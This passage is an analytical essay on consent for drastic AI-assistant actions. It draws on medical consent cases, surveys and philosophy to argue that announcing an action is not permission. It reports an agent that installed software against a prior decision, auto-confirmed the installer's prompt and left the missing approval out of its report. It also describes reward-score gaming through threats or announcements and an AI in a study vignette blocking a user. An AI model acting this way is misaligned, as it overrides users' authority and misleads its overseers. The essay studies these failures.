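| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

The ruling therefore had a small effect that disappeared within a year. A week after the ruling, only the 40% of participants who said they had heard of it showed the effect. Their average expectation score was 3.19, compared with 2.88 for the rest, who did not differ significantly from the people surveyed before the ruling. Answers about physical searches did not change significantly at any point.

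The survey also provides slight evidence that people distinguish prediction from permission. Half the participants imagined an arrest for possessing cocaine, and the other half imagined an arrest for attempted murder. The crime affected their answers to the expectation question but not to the warrant question. Kugler and Strahilevitz suggest that some participants thought the expectation question was about what the police would bother to do, and the warrant question was about what the law allows.

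These results count against relying on general notices. If a developer's terms of service say that the assistant may delete large files, most users will probably not notice, and many of those who do will have forgotten a year later. The Supreme Court at least had the authority to change the rule it was announcing, while an assistant has no such authority over the user's photographs.

A direct message from a user's own assistant is different. At the end of the survey, Kugler and Strahilevitz told everyone in the three later samples what the Court had decided and asked about the phone searches again. Among people who had not heard of the ruling, the average expectation score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the increase between the first two surveys. The share of searches they thought needed a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. Kugler and Strahilevitz suspect that participants were partly repeating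 what they had just read, and they consider this the wrong way to study public opinion about privacy.

An assistant's announcement is a better case for studying a surprise score. The assistant tells one person about one action that it will carry out itself, so the message is good evidence of what will happen. The user doesn't have to remember the message for a year, because the developer measures the user's expectation when the assistant acts. If the developer measures it by asking users, those who merely repeat the announcement will lower the penalty as much as those who believe it.

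The study is also limited because *Riley* gave people more privacy, while the imagined television announcement would take privacy away. Kugler and Strahilevitz assume that people would react similarly to both kinds of news, but they had no ruling that reduced privacy to test. They also can't rule out that expectations change over decades as people get used to new police practices. Even then, people may get used to a practice without accepting it. An earlier survey they cite, by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, found that people still considered it highly intrusive for police to use informants or inspect bank records, many years after courts had approved both.

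Stable survey answers don't fully answer Amsterdam's objection either. Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that the real worry is that courts may treat improperly reduced expectations as a reason to withhold protection. This would be wrong even if it happened rarely. Donelson would drop the first step of the *Katz* test, so that courts no longer ask what the person actually expected. A developer could not do the same and keep the surprise score as it stands, because the score measures only what the user actually expected.

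No American government has made an announcement like the one in the footnote. Kugler and Strahilevitz think the closest real case is the start of compulsory baggage screening for air passengers in 1973. A government would need a motive for such an announcement and would have to put up with the protests, but an assistant needs no motive, because training can give it the habit of announcing drastic actions.

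### When a warning is enough

Being told is still useful. The jury in *Smith v Baker* faulted the employers for having no means of warning the men when the crane was about to swing a stone. A warning would not have made the driller willing to bear the risk, but it could have let him step aside.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the value of warnings in the sixth chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a city has to move hazardous waste away from a residential area. Leaving it there would be dangerous, but moving it will release some harmful material into the air. Officials take precautions, such as fencing off the site, and warn people to keep away. One resident hears the warning, goes to look out of curiosity, and is harmed.

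Scanlon thinks that this resident has no good complaint against the city, and he explains this by the value of having the choice. The city gave residents a good opportunity to avoid the harm and did enough to protect them in other ways, so it had already done what it owed them before anyone went near the site. He rejects the explanation that people forfeit their complaint when they knowingly choose to run a risk.

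On this account, whether a warning is enough depends on what the warned person can do with it. Residents can easily protect themselves by staying away. An owner told of the deletion an hour ahead could copy the photographs to another drive, but one told seconds ahead can't do anything. Scanlon's account explains why the earlier announcement is better, even though both get the same surprise score.

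An hour's warning does not make the deletion acceptable. The city had to move the waste, and it had the authority to do so without every resident's agreement. The assistant could have cleared the temporary files instead, and the photographs belong to the user, so it needed the user's permission to delete them. A warning gives the user time to object, but the assistant still lacks permission if the user doesn't respond.

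A warning can be enough when the user has already authorized the action and only needs time to prepare. Suppose a user has told the assistant to install updates every night. When the assistant writes that the computer will restart in ten minutes, it doesn't need to ask again, because the earlier instruction gave it permission. The message lets the user save an open document. If the user had only asked the assistant to proofread that document, the same message would be an overreach.

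Ordinary people seem divided about how much a user's knowledge matters. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented conversations in which an AI misbehaved. In one, the AI answers a question and then reveals that it has been using the person's entire chat history to improve its performance and make more money. Six people called this bad, six called it good, and most of the others had mixed feelings.

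Those who called it bad mainly objected that the user had apparently not consented, or that it was unclear how the AI was using the data. Ten of those with mixed feelings weighed the lack of consent or privacy against benefits such as better performance or the AI's openness. Five people suggested that the user should have known better and had no reason to be surprised. They would presumably have even less sympathy for a user the AI had warned, but this AI disclosed its practice only afterwards, so the study doesn't show how people judge a user who was told in advance. With 28 participants, the study can show that both reactions exist but not how common they are.

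### Announcements with a condition attached

An assistant might also write, "I will delete the photo archive unless you buy more storage today." This is a threat, even though it gives the user a way to save the photographs that the plain announcement does not. The assistant has no right to delete them, so it is demanding payment for something the user already had. A message that ends "unless you object" is different because it demands only an answer.

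A warning can have the same grammatical form as a threat. "You will lose the photographs unless you replace this disk" is a warning if the disk is failing, because the assistant is reporting a danger it didn't create. "I will wipe the disk at six, so copy anything you want to keep" is also a warning if the user has booked a repair and agreed to the wipe. So a developer can't tell a threat from a warning without knowing what the user had authorized before the message arrived.

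The threat does even better on the surprise score than the plain announcement. After a plain announcement, the assistant loses points if it spares the archive. A user who believes the threat expects the assistant to spare the archive if they pay and delete it if they don't, so the assistant can do what it said in either case with almost no penalty. If the developer also rewards something the user can be pressured into doing, such as buying storage, training could favor threats over plain announcements.

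Giving in to a threat does not authorize what the assistant wants. A user who replies, "Delete my old films instead," has chosen to lose the films rather than the photographs, but only because the assistant offered no acceptable alternative. Marshall's objection applies here too, since the user has hardly accepted a loss they had no realistic way to avoid.

Another conversation in Banks's study contained a threat of this kind. A worker asks an AI for a leisure activity, and the AI blocks everything unrelated to work for 48 hours. When the worker protests, it promises further restrictions if anyone tries to override it. The AI is entirely open about what it is doing, yet 21 of the 28 people judged its behavior bad. The other seven had mixed or ambiguous views, and most of them were unsure whether the worker had asked for the restrictions or a manager had approved them.

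## What informed-consent law keeps apart

A doctor who proposes an operation usually explains it and asks for permission in one conversation. Courts have had to separate the two because patients have sued doctors who did only one. A doctor who operates without permission commits battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without authority, even if the patient knew all about the operation. If the doctor had permission but didn't mention a serious risk, the wrong is usually negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

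An assistant that announces a drastic action without asking permission is like a doctor who explains a procedure without asking for consent. The cases on permission therefore apply to it most directly, but the cases on disclosure show what a good announcement would have to contain.

### Permission for one ear

Justice Brown, writing for the Supreme Court of Minnesota, set out the rule on permission in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905). A woman consulted an ear specialist about her right ear. He found a polyp and what appeared to be diseased bone, and she agreed to have them removed. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it in worse condition than the right. He showed it to her family doctor, who was there at her request and agreed with the diagnosis. The specialist then operated on the left ear instead.

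Brown accepted that the operation was skilful and generally beneficial, though the patient said it had damaged her hearing. He still held that it was an assault and battery unless she had consented or an emergency excused it. A patient who agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Good faith and a good result could reduce the damages but could not replace consent. The surgeon argued that the family doctor had consented by not objecting. Brown replied that the patient had brought her doctor along to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. The jury had awarded her $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive, so the case went back for a new trial.

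The patient in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1914, had partly foreseen her operation. Mary Schloendorff had a lump that her doctors said they could identify only by examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told one of them that there must be no operation. When a nurse began to prepare her for surgery that night, she kept asking whether the nurse understood that nobody was going to operate on her. The nurse answered that an ether examination needed the same preparation. The next day, Schloendorff repeated her refusal to the doctor giving the gas. Surgeons removed a tumor while she was unconscious, gangrene developed in her arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

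The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but the appeal court had to take her story as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the wrong was trespass and not merely negligence, because every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The hospital still won, because Cardozo did not regard the surgeons as its servants. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), which draws on recently discovered records, notes that scholars had already questioned the case's reputation as a landmark of patient self-determination, and proposes another reading. The case's rule on permission is secure, because it matches *Mohr* and later courts adopted it.

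The woman in *Mohr* had no idea that anything was wrong with her left ear, while Schloendorff had seen the preparations and was worried enough to ask about them repeatedly. Schloendorff's surgeons would have surprised their patient less than the ear specialist did, but this didn't improve their legal position. Her case was if anything stronger, because she had expressly refused.

According to LSU Law, a public-health law site at Louisiana State University, unauthorized touching is battery even if no one meant harm, so forcing beneficial care on an unwilling patient is battery. Courts also read permission narrowly. In a handout on consent, Joel Donovan cites a doctor who was liable for trespass after injecting a woman's left arm when she had asked for the injection in her right, and a case in which consent to a toe operation did not cover back surgery. If a patient sets a condition, such as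 whose blood the hospital may use in a transfusion, a doctor who ignores it has no permission at all.

### The duty to explain the risks

According to LSU Law, consent originally required a doctor to tell the patient what the treatment was, but not what might go wrong. Suits over undisclosed risks became common in the United States only in the 1960s.

The best-known informed-consent decision is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which Judge Robinson (1972) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A surgeon told a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with severe back pain that he needed a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra. The typist raised no objection. The surgeon did not mention that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the surgery,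 the patient fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralyzed from the waist down.

Most American courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. Robinson rejected that test because it would let the profession make a decision that belongs to the patient. He held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding. The patient doesn't have to ask first, since people who are ill, frightened or in awe of the doctor often don't know what to ask. The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury could decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was serious enough to require disclosure.

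The young man could sue only because the law treats battery and negligence as separate wrongs. He filed his claim about two years after he turned twenty-one, which was past the one-year limit for battery but within the three-year limit for negligence.

Five months later, Justice Mosk (1972) distinguished the two wrongs in *Cobbs v. Grant*, writing for the Supreme Court of California. A surgeon had explained an ulcer operation to his patient but had not mentioned any of its risks. The operation injured the man's spleen, which happens in about 5% of such operations, and the surgeon had to remove it. The patient then developed a new ulcer, had half his stomach removed, and bled internally when a suture dissolved too early.

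Under Mosk's rule, a doctor commits battery by obtaining consent to one treatment and performing a substantially different one. In one of his examples, a patient agreed to a hernia operation and the surgeon also removed both her ovaries. If the doctor performs the agreed treatment and an undisclosed risk occurs, the claim is for negligence. The hernia surgeon deliberately went beyond what the patient had agreed to, while the ulcer surgeon stayed within his patient's consent but may have been careless about what he told the patient beforehand.

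The label affects what a patient must prove and what they can recover. A patient who sues for battery doesn't need expert testimony about customary practice and may win punitive damages, and the doctor's malpractice insurance might not pay. A patient who sues over a failure to disclose risks must also show that a prudent person who knew them would have refused. Mosk called the choice of label a close question, and courts in some other states had treated nondisclosure as battery.

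On this reasoning, an announcement would hurt a surgeon's defense. If the ear specialist had told his patient, as she was going under, that he would also operate on her left ear, he would have proved that he meant to exceed her permission.

English judges made a similar distinction. *Chatterton v Gerson*, a Hong Kong Polytechnic University summary of a case reported in 1981, describes a patient whose hernia operation left a painful scar. Two further operations failed to relieve the pain, and she lost the feeling in her right leg and foot. She argued that her consent was invalid because her doctor had not warned her about numbness. The court held that consent is real if the patient knows "in broad terms" what the procedure is, so her claim in battery failed. Her negligence claim also failed, since she had to prove both that the doctor should have warned her and that she would have refused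 if warned. The court added that withholding information in bad faith does invalidate consent. In *Afshar v Chester* (2002), the Court of Appeal followed this distinction and found a surgeon who had not warned his patient of a risk liable in negligence, but not in trespass.

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, then changed what British doctors have to disclose. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was just over five feet tall, and was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once she was worried about the baby's size. The baby's shoulder got stuck, the delivery took another 12 minutes, and a lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

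The Scottish courts had rejected the claim after asking whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test and decided in Montgomery's favor. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Kerr and Reed stated the duty to get permission separately, before the duty to inform. An adult of sound mind decides which treatment to have, if any, and the doctor must get her consent before interfering with her body.

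The surgeon in *Canterbury* did not tell his patient about a risk because he feared that patients would turn down surgery they needed. The obstetrician in *Montgomery* kept quiet for much the same reason, saying that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. An assistant trained on the surprise score has a similar reason not to ask permission, since the user might say no.

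The difference between an announcement and a request came up in the *Montgomery* evidence. The health board's lawyer asked one of Montgomery's experts whether he would criticize a hypothetical doctor who mentioned that there were risks, said she thought they should try for a vaginal delivery, and promised a caesarean if anything went wrong. Up to that point, the doctor has only announced her plan. The expert said he could accept this, provided that she then asked, "Are you happy with that decision?"

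### How far the two duties overlap

Robinson also wrote that an uninformed consent "does not confer the necessary authority" for an operation. If so, poor disclosure invalidates the consent, and the duty to disclose and the duty to get consent look like one duty. Tan similarly observes, in an article on failures of medical advice, that a failure to inform can amount to either trespass or negligence.

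The English cases suggest that permission requires some disclosure, but that no amount of disclosure is enough without the patient's agreement. A patient can't permit an operation without knowing roughly what it is, so a doctor must disclose its broad nature to get permission. The doctor also has a further duty to explain the risks and alternatives, but one who neglects it may still have valid permission.

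*Border v Lewisham*, a 2015 case, also blurred the labels. Enable Law's *Consent for Medical Treatment* describes a 64-year-old woman who came to a London emergency department with a broken right arm. A junior doctor wanted to put a cannula, a thin tube for giving fluids or drugs, into a vein as a precaution. She told him that she had recently had surgery on her left breast and the nearby lymph nodes and, according to Borrett (2015), that a cannula in her left arm carried a risk of swelling. The doctor made what the trial judge called "a quick and silent decision" to use that arm anyway, and the arm was injured.

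The trial judge found that this was recognized practice and so not negligent. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Mental Health Law Online's *Border v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2015) quotes the court as saying that the absence of consent "leads inexorably" to a breach of duty. In England, treating someone without permission can therefore be negligence as well as battery. But consent remained a separate question from medical judgment, because the doctor's sound medical reasons for choosing the left arm did not settle whether the patient had agreed. University Hospital Southampton's *consent for a cannula* suggests that he should have explained the choice between a possible complication later and the immediate danger of having no cannula. If she still refused, it would have been prudent to reassess her capacity to decide and seek a second opinion.

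The law is more lenient about disclosure than about permission. Robinson notes that failing to reveal a risk has no legal consequence unless the risk occurs and causes harm. NHS Resolution's *Case of note* reports that in 2017 the Court of Appeal refused to award extra damages for the loss of autonomy itself when a hospital had not obtained informed consent. This leniency comes from rules about compensation, so a developer doesn't have to copy it. An assistant that forgets to mention the missing backup has failed to disclose something material, even if the user later finds a copy.

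### What consent consists of

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone else to carry out a proposal, with a substantial understanding of it and without being controlled by others. The second is institutionally effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A patient who signs a form without reading it may give effective consent without autonomously authorizing anything. A mature fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorize a treatment even though the rules treat her consent as invalid because of her age.

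They also argued that a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has not authorized the treatment. Someone who authorizes an act uses their own right to decide, takes responsibility for the decision, and gives another person the authority to act on it. A user who reads "I am going to delete the photo archive" and shrugs has probably done none of these.

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, divides consent into seven elements, including the doctor's recommendation. An announcement can supply very few of them.

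| Element | What it requires | Can an announcement supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person is able to understand and decide. | No |
| Voluntariness | Nobody else controls the decision. | No, and a threat can take it away |
| Disclosure | The person receives the material information. | Yes |
| Recommendation | The professional proposes a plan. | Partly, since it presents the plan as settled |
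| Understanding | The person grasps the information and the plan. | It can help |
| Decision | The person chooses a plan. | No |
| Authorization | The person permits someone to carry it out. | No |

The announcement in the photo archive example is poor even as disclosure, because it leaves out that the archive has no backup and that the assistant could clear some space by deleting temporary files and old installers instead. Both facts are material under the *Montgomery* standard. Yet this one sentence removed almost all of the surprise penalty. A fuller announcement would complete the disclosure, but the user would still have to decide and give authorization.

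### Told or not, permitted or not

Disclosure and authorization can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. For each one, the table lists a medical case, an assistant case and the surprisal of the deletion. The surprisal values are based on the assumption that a user who has just agreed to a deletion has a credence of 0.98 that the assistant will carry it out.

| | The person has the material facts | The person lacks them |
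|---|---|---|
| **The person gave permission** | A woman hears the risks of both kinds of delivery and chooses a caesarean. A user learns that the archive has no backup and tells the assistant to delete it (0.03 bits). | A man agrees to an ulcer operation without hearing of the risk to his spleen. A user agrees to delete the archive, wrongly believing that a backup exists (0.03 bits). |
| **The person did not** | A surgeon explains an operation fully, the patient refuses, and the surgeon operates. An assistant announces the deletion, mentions the missing backup, and deletes the archive (0.08 bits). | A surgeon operates on the left ear of an unconscious woman who agreed to surgery on the right. An assistant deletes the archive without a word (8.97 bits). |

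The surprise score separates the silent deletion from the other three but barely distinguishes among those three. With 5 points for the freed space, the permitted deletion scores 4.97 and the announced one 4.92, so permission adds 0.05 points. That advantage disappears if the assistant, when it is going to spare the archive, sends the announcement only 0.001% of the time instead of 0.01%. The user's credence after the announcement is then 0.994, and the announced deletion scores 4.99, more than the permitted one.

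Changing the numbers would not solve the problem. If the user is equally sure in two conversations that the assistant will delete the archive, both deletions get the same penalty, even if the user said yes in one and no in the other.

The score is not a reliable measure of disclosure either. The user who wrongly believes there is a backup expects the deletion, so the penalty is tiny. Losing the only copy will shock them, but the score leaves this out because it measures how much the user expects the action, not its consequences.

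None of the court cases above fully fits the lower-left cell of the table, where the doctor explains everything and then operates without consent, though Schloendorff's comes closest. Such cases are probably rare because a conscious patient who hears an unwelcome plan can leave. A computer user has no such defense and may not even be at the keyboard.

### What a designer can take from the cases

The jury in *Cobbs* returned a single verdict of $23,800 against the surgeon, without saying whether it blamed his surgery or his failure to obtain informed consent. Mosk found too little evidence of bad surgery and couldn't tell which ground the jury had relied on, so he had to send the case back for a new trial. A developer who collects only one number for each action will have the same difficulty. It is better to record what the assistant told the user, and when, separately from what the user did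 to permit the action, because even a long and honest disclosure can't make up for a lack of permission.

The permission should also name the act. "Yes, delete the 2009–2023 photo folder" has a clear scope, but "Yes, clean things up" could answer almost any question. The record should include any conditions the user sets. "Yes, once you've copied it to the external drive" does not permit deletion before the copy is finished, just as a patient's agreement to a transfusion of particular blood does not cover any other blood.

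When the act changes, the assistant has to ask again. The ear specialist could have let his patient wake up and told her what he had found, though she would then have needed a second anaesthetic for any surgery. Mosk's test of a substantially different treatment gives a sensible threshold, since users don't want to be asked again because the assistant found eleven temporary files instead of ten. Sometimes the act stays the same but the facts change. If the user agreed to delete a folder because it was backed up, and the assistant then discovers that the backup is corrupt, the user's decision rested on a false belief. The corrupt backup is as material as any risk in *Montgomery*.

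Users must also be able to withdraw permission. None of the court cases above was decided on a withdrawal of consent, but a right to decide would mean little if it ended once someone agreed. Schloendorff told a doctor, a nurse and the man giving her gas that there must be no operation, and surgeons operated anyway. An assistant that splits a job among several programs can fail in the same way if the user tells one to stop while another is deleting files. The surprise score offers little protection here. A user who has said stop expects the assistant to stop, so continuing would at first be penalized, but the assistant can remove most of the penalty by announcing, "I am continuing with the deletion."

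### Where medicine is a poor guide

Doctors may treat a patient without asking in an emergency. Brown would have excused a surgeon who treats an unconscious accident victim, or who finds something during an authorized operation that endangers the patient's life or health. Robinson required that the patient be unable to consent, and that the harm of not treating be imminent and outweigh the harm of the treatment. Even then, the doctor should try to reach a relative if there is time. The exception is narrower than some doctors have hoped. The ear specialist claimed an emergency, but the diseased ear had given his patient no trouble, and Brown left the question to a jury. In *Border*, the doctor inserted the cannula as a precaution, before any emergency had happened.

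An assistant might meet Robinson's conditions if it disconnected the user's computer from the network at three in the morning because malicious software had begun encrypting files. The user is asleep, the damage is under way, and reconnecting takes a moment. A nearly full disk wouldn't meet the conditions. In the malware case, the surprise score makes the opposite mistake, because it penalizes a rescue that the user did not foresee.

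The analogy is weakest on what counts as being unavailable. Unconscious patients are a small minority, but an assistant's user is away from the screen for most of the day. If every absence counted as incapacity, the exception would cover nearly everything the assistant does. A developer would do better to limit the exception to steps that prevent imminent damage and that the user can undo when they return.

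Few users want an assistant that asks before emptying the trash, and medicine doesn't demand the equivalent. Mosk observes that the risks of an ordinary blood test include abscess, blood poisoning and death, and says that a doctor need not go through them. He also allows patients to decline to hear about risks, as do Kerr and Reed, so a patient can waive the disclosure and still give permission. A user can do the same by saying, "Delete the lot, and spare me the details."

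General permission has limits. Brown quotes an Illinois decision holding that someone who asks a doctor to examine, diagnose and prescribe has not agreed to a major operation. *Border* adds that even a minor procedure needs permission once the patient has objected. An assistant with standing permission to tidy the desktop should therefore stop if the user says, "Not that folder."

Assistants also act much faster than surgeons. If an assistant took 300 actions an hour and the user spent ten seconds approving each, approvals would take 50 minutes, and people tend to approve such prompts without much thought. Surgery avoids this problem because the patient authorizes a procedure, not each stitch. Brown left methods of treatment almost entirely to the doctor's judgment but reserved the choice of operation for the patient. An assistant could likewise have permission for a task and ask only about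 drastic actions. If one action in a hundred were drastic, the user would get three requests an hour.

But surgeons have fairly settled ideas about where one operation ends and another begins, and AI assistants do not. An assistant that decides for itself which actions are drastic may decide in its own favor. It might also delete a photo archive one picture at a time, with no single deletion large enough to require a request. A permission therefore has to limit the total effect of a task as well as its individual steps.

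One objection to comparing files with bodies is that courts protect bodily integrity with particular force, and most people would rather lose files than an organ. This difference affects how severe a penalty should be more than whether permission is necessary, since owners also have the right to decide what happens to their property. The two cases also differ in who knows more. Robinson and Mosk based the duty to disclose partly on the patient's dependence on the doctor's expertise. An assistant may know more than the user about disk space, but the user knows far more about what the photographs mean to them. The assistant can't learn that from the files, which is a further reason to ask.

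Consent forms show how such a system can decay. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, a signature on an unread form is effective consent without autonomous authorization, and a click on "Allow" can be the same. A developer who rewards the click could end up with an assistant that is good at getting clicks. Hospitals have not solved this problem, and the courts have partly avoided it. Robinson judges whether the doctor made a reasonable effort to explain, and accepts that the patient may not fully understand. A developer will probably have to judge the assistant by a similar standard, because logs record what the assistant wrote and what the user clicked but not what the user understood. Logs would at least make the plainest failures visible, such as consent obtained after the act. In *Canterbury*, the patient's mother signed the consent form for the laminectomy after the surgeon had finished it.

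## Deciding whether the user's response counts as a yes

"Yes, delete the 2009–2023 photo folder" is a clear answer to a clear request, but users often give less than that. They may not answer, or they may type something like "go on" or click "Allow" while distracted. Authorization is the element of consent that an assistant can never supply for itself, so an assistant that reads too much into a weak response is again acting only on its own announcement.

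### Silence

People sometimes consent by saying nothing. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarizes an example from the philosopher's 1976 article. At a company meeting, the chairman tells the board that it will meet next Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented to the new time, including any who resent it. For Simmons, consent is an act that gives someone else a right, and a person can consent without approving of the result.

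He thought silence could be such an act only under five conditions:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the silent person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when the period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not cost the person dearly.

Simmons imagined a board whose members could object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow, so their silence would not be evidence of consent. He was arguing against the idea that citizens consent to their government by staying quiet. He thought their silence met few, if any, of the conditions for counting as consent.

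The message "I will delete the photo archive in ten minutes unless you object" could meet all five conditions. Ten minutes may be long enough, the deadline is clear, and the user can stop the deletion with one word and lose nothing by doing so. If the user has read the message and knows that silence will count, Simmons would probably say that a silent user has consented. The first condition is the difficult one for the assistant. A chairman can see who is in the room, but an assistant usually knows only that it sent a message and got no reply, which also happens when the user is asleep.

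English judges considered a deadline of this kind in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse wanted to buy his nephew's horse, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. He offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine." The nephew never replied, but he meant to accept, and he told the auctioneer who was selling his farm stock that the horse was already sold. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him and lost because the horse had never become his. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had no right to impose a sale on his nephew just because the nephew hadn't written back to refuse.

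The nephew's silence did not count as acceptance even though he was willing. By the same reasoning, an assistant that correctly guesses that the user wouldn't mind still has no permission. Lawyers have disputed the decision, partly because the nephew's instruction to the auctioneer looks like acceptance. A later court also inferred acceptance when a customer went seven months without rejecting an insurance policy. But it is hard to dispute that the uncle could not decide on his own that silence would bind his nephew. An assistant that adds "unless you object" to an announcement is trying to do the same to its user.

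The user, however, can decide that silence will count as a yes. The philosopher Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, changes the boardroom example so that one member is daydreaming and misses the chairman's question. Edward thinks this member may still have consented, since he was responsible for not listening and may even have agreed when he joined the board that silence would bind him. Under Joseph Raz's definition, as quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, the daydreamer's silence would not be consent, because he didn't believe it would change what someone else was entitled or obliged to do.

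A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because most absent users are unlike the daydreamer. A board member is supposed to listen at meetings, whereas people delegate work to an assistant so that they can stop watching it, and they are hardly at fault for missing a message. Edward's second point is more useful. A user who deliberately switches on a setting such as "go ahead if I don't answer within an hour" has agreed to a rule about their own silence, unlike a user who has never heard of the setting.

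Some coding agents already start work if the user doesn't respond. According to Cognition's documentation page *Interactive Planning*, its agent Devin shows the user a plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback, and then starts work by default. The user can click "Wait for my approval" or change the setting. Cognition's post *Devin 2.1* (May 2025) describes a different default, in which Devin waits only when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeds, taking feedback as it works. The company also planned to retire the setting, but the documentation still described the thirty-second wait in July 2026. One of the two pages is probably out of date, so a team that depends on either default should test it first.

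Thirty seconds may be enough for a user who is looking at the plan, but not for one who has stepped away. The other default relies on a confidence rating, which helps predict whether the work will succeed but doesn't show whether the user has agreed to it. Cognition reports that Devin's tasks with a green rating were twice as likely as those with a red one to end in code that the team accepted. But an assistant could be completely confident in its plan to delete the photo archive even if the user hasn't approved it.

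Google's coding agent Jules also has a timer. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, the user can approve a plan by clicking a button, but if they navigate away, Jules will eventually approve it. Google does not state how long this takes, so a user who relies on the documentation cannot know how long they have to object. A user who has left the page is also probably not reading the plan.

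A timer can also turn silence into a refusal. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes asking for plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before changing any code, and then switching to another task. The user came back to a message from the agent claiming that they had rejected plan mode. According to a reply in the thread, requests to approve a mode change expire after 15 seconds. If this happens while the user is working in another program, Cursor reports a refusal to the agent. Notifications do not extend the deadline.

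Treating a missing answer as a no is normally safer, but here it cancelled a precaution the user had asked for. Software should record "no answer" separately from yes and no.

These timers mostly govern plans for code, which a team can throw away if it dislikes the result, but the photographs have no backup. For a drastic action, silence should therefore count as no answer, however long it lasts. The assistant can leave the request open and meanwhile continue with the parts of the task the user has already authorized, such as clearing the temporary files. If silence counted as a yes, training could also favor an assistant that sends its requests when the user is unlikely to see them, such as at three in the morning.

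### A vague reply

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a University of Cincinnati lab that treated a vague reply as permission. The lab ran six AI agents. The primary agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any command on the lab's system. An oversight agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the work.

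The lab's principal investigator asked both agents about a new tool for developers. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown that the lab needed the tool, and the investigator agreed to postpone the installation. The oversight agent then told the primary agent to "stand down", and the primary agent acknowledged the message. The table gives the rest of the incident, with times counted from when the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion.

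| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The primary agent acknowledges the decision not to install the tool. |
| 0 | The investigator forwards the thread. |
| Within 2 minutes | The investigator asks for "any insights from today". The agent calls the lab's systems brittle and presents the tool as the solution. |
| 2–3 minutes | The investigator replies "Continué". The agent writes, in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install", and runs the first command in the same turn. The installer asks for confirmation, and the attempt fails. |
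| 4 minutes | The agent runs the command again with an option that answers yes automatically. This installs 107 add-ons and overwrites the list of the lab's own 17. |
| 7 minutes | The agent installs a further package for the whole system. |
| 10 minutes | The agent tries to install another package with administrator rights, which it does not have. |
| 12 minutes | The investigator writes, "Wait, what are you installing?" and then "Stop." The agent stops. |
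| 18 hours | The oversight agent finds and removes the system-wide package. |
| 3 days | A full review finds the 107 add-ons and the overwritten list. |

The investigator, who often mixed Spanish and English, used "continué" to mean "keep talking". Cuadros and Maiga accept that it was ambiguous, because the agent had just recommended the tool and the word could be read as mild approval. But the agent had not asked whether to install anything, so the investigator had no question to say yes to. It had also acknowledged a decision against this installation six hours earlier. Asking "Do you want me to install it after all?" would have settled the matter.

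"With your approval, I will proceed" sounds like a request, but the agent did not wait for approval, so the message was an announcement. It did not prepare the investigator, since he had to ask what was going on. A language model estimating his expectations from the transcript might still conclude that he expected the installation, because the agent had announced it explicitly.

The installer's prompt gave the agent a second chance to get a person's decision, but the agent answered it on the user's behalf. An agent cannot authorize an action by confirming it itself. In its first report to the oversight agent, the agent explained that the process had failed because a required program was missing, but did not mention that nobody had approved the installation. A developer checking for permission should read what the user wrote, because the agent's summary may assume that permission was given.

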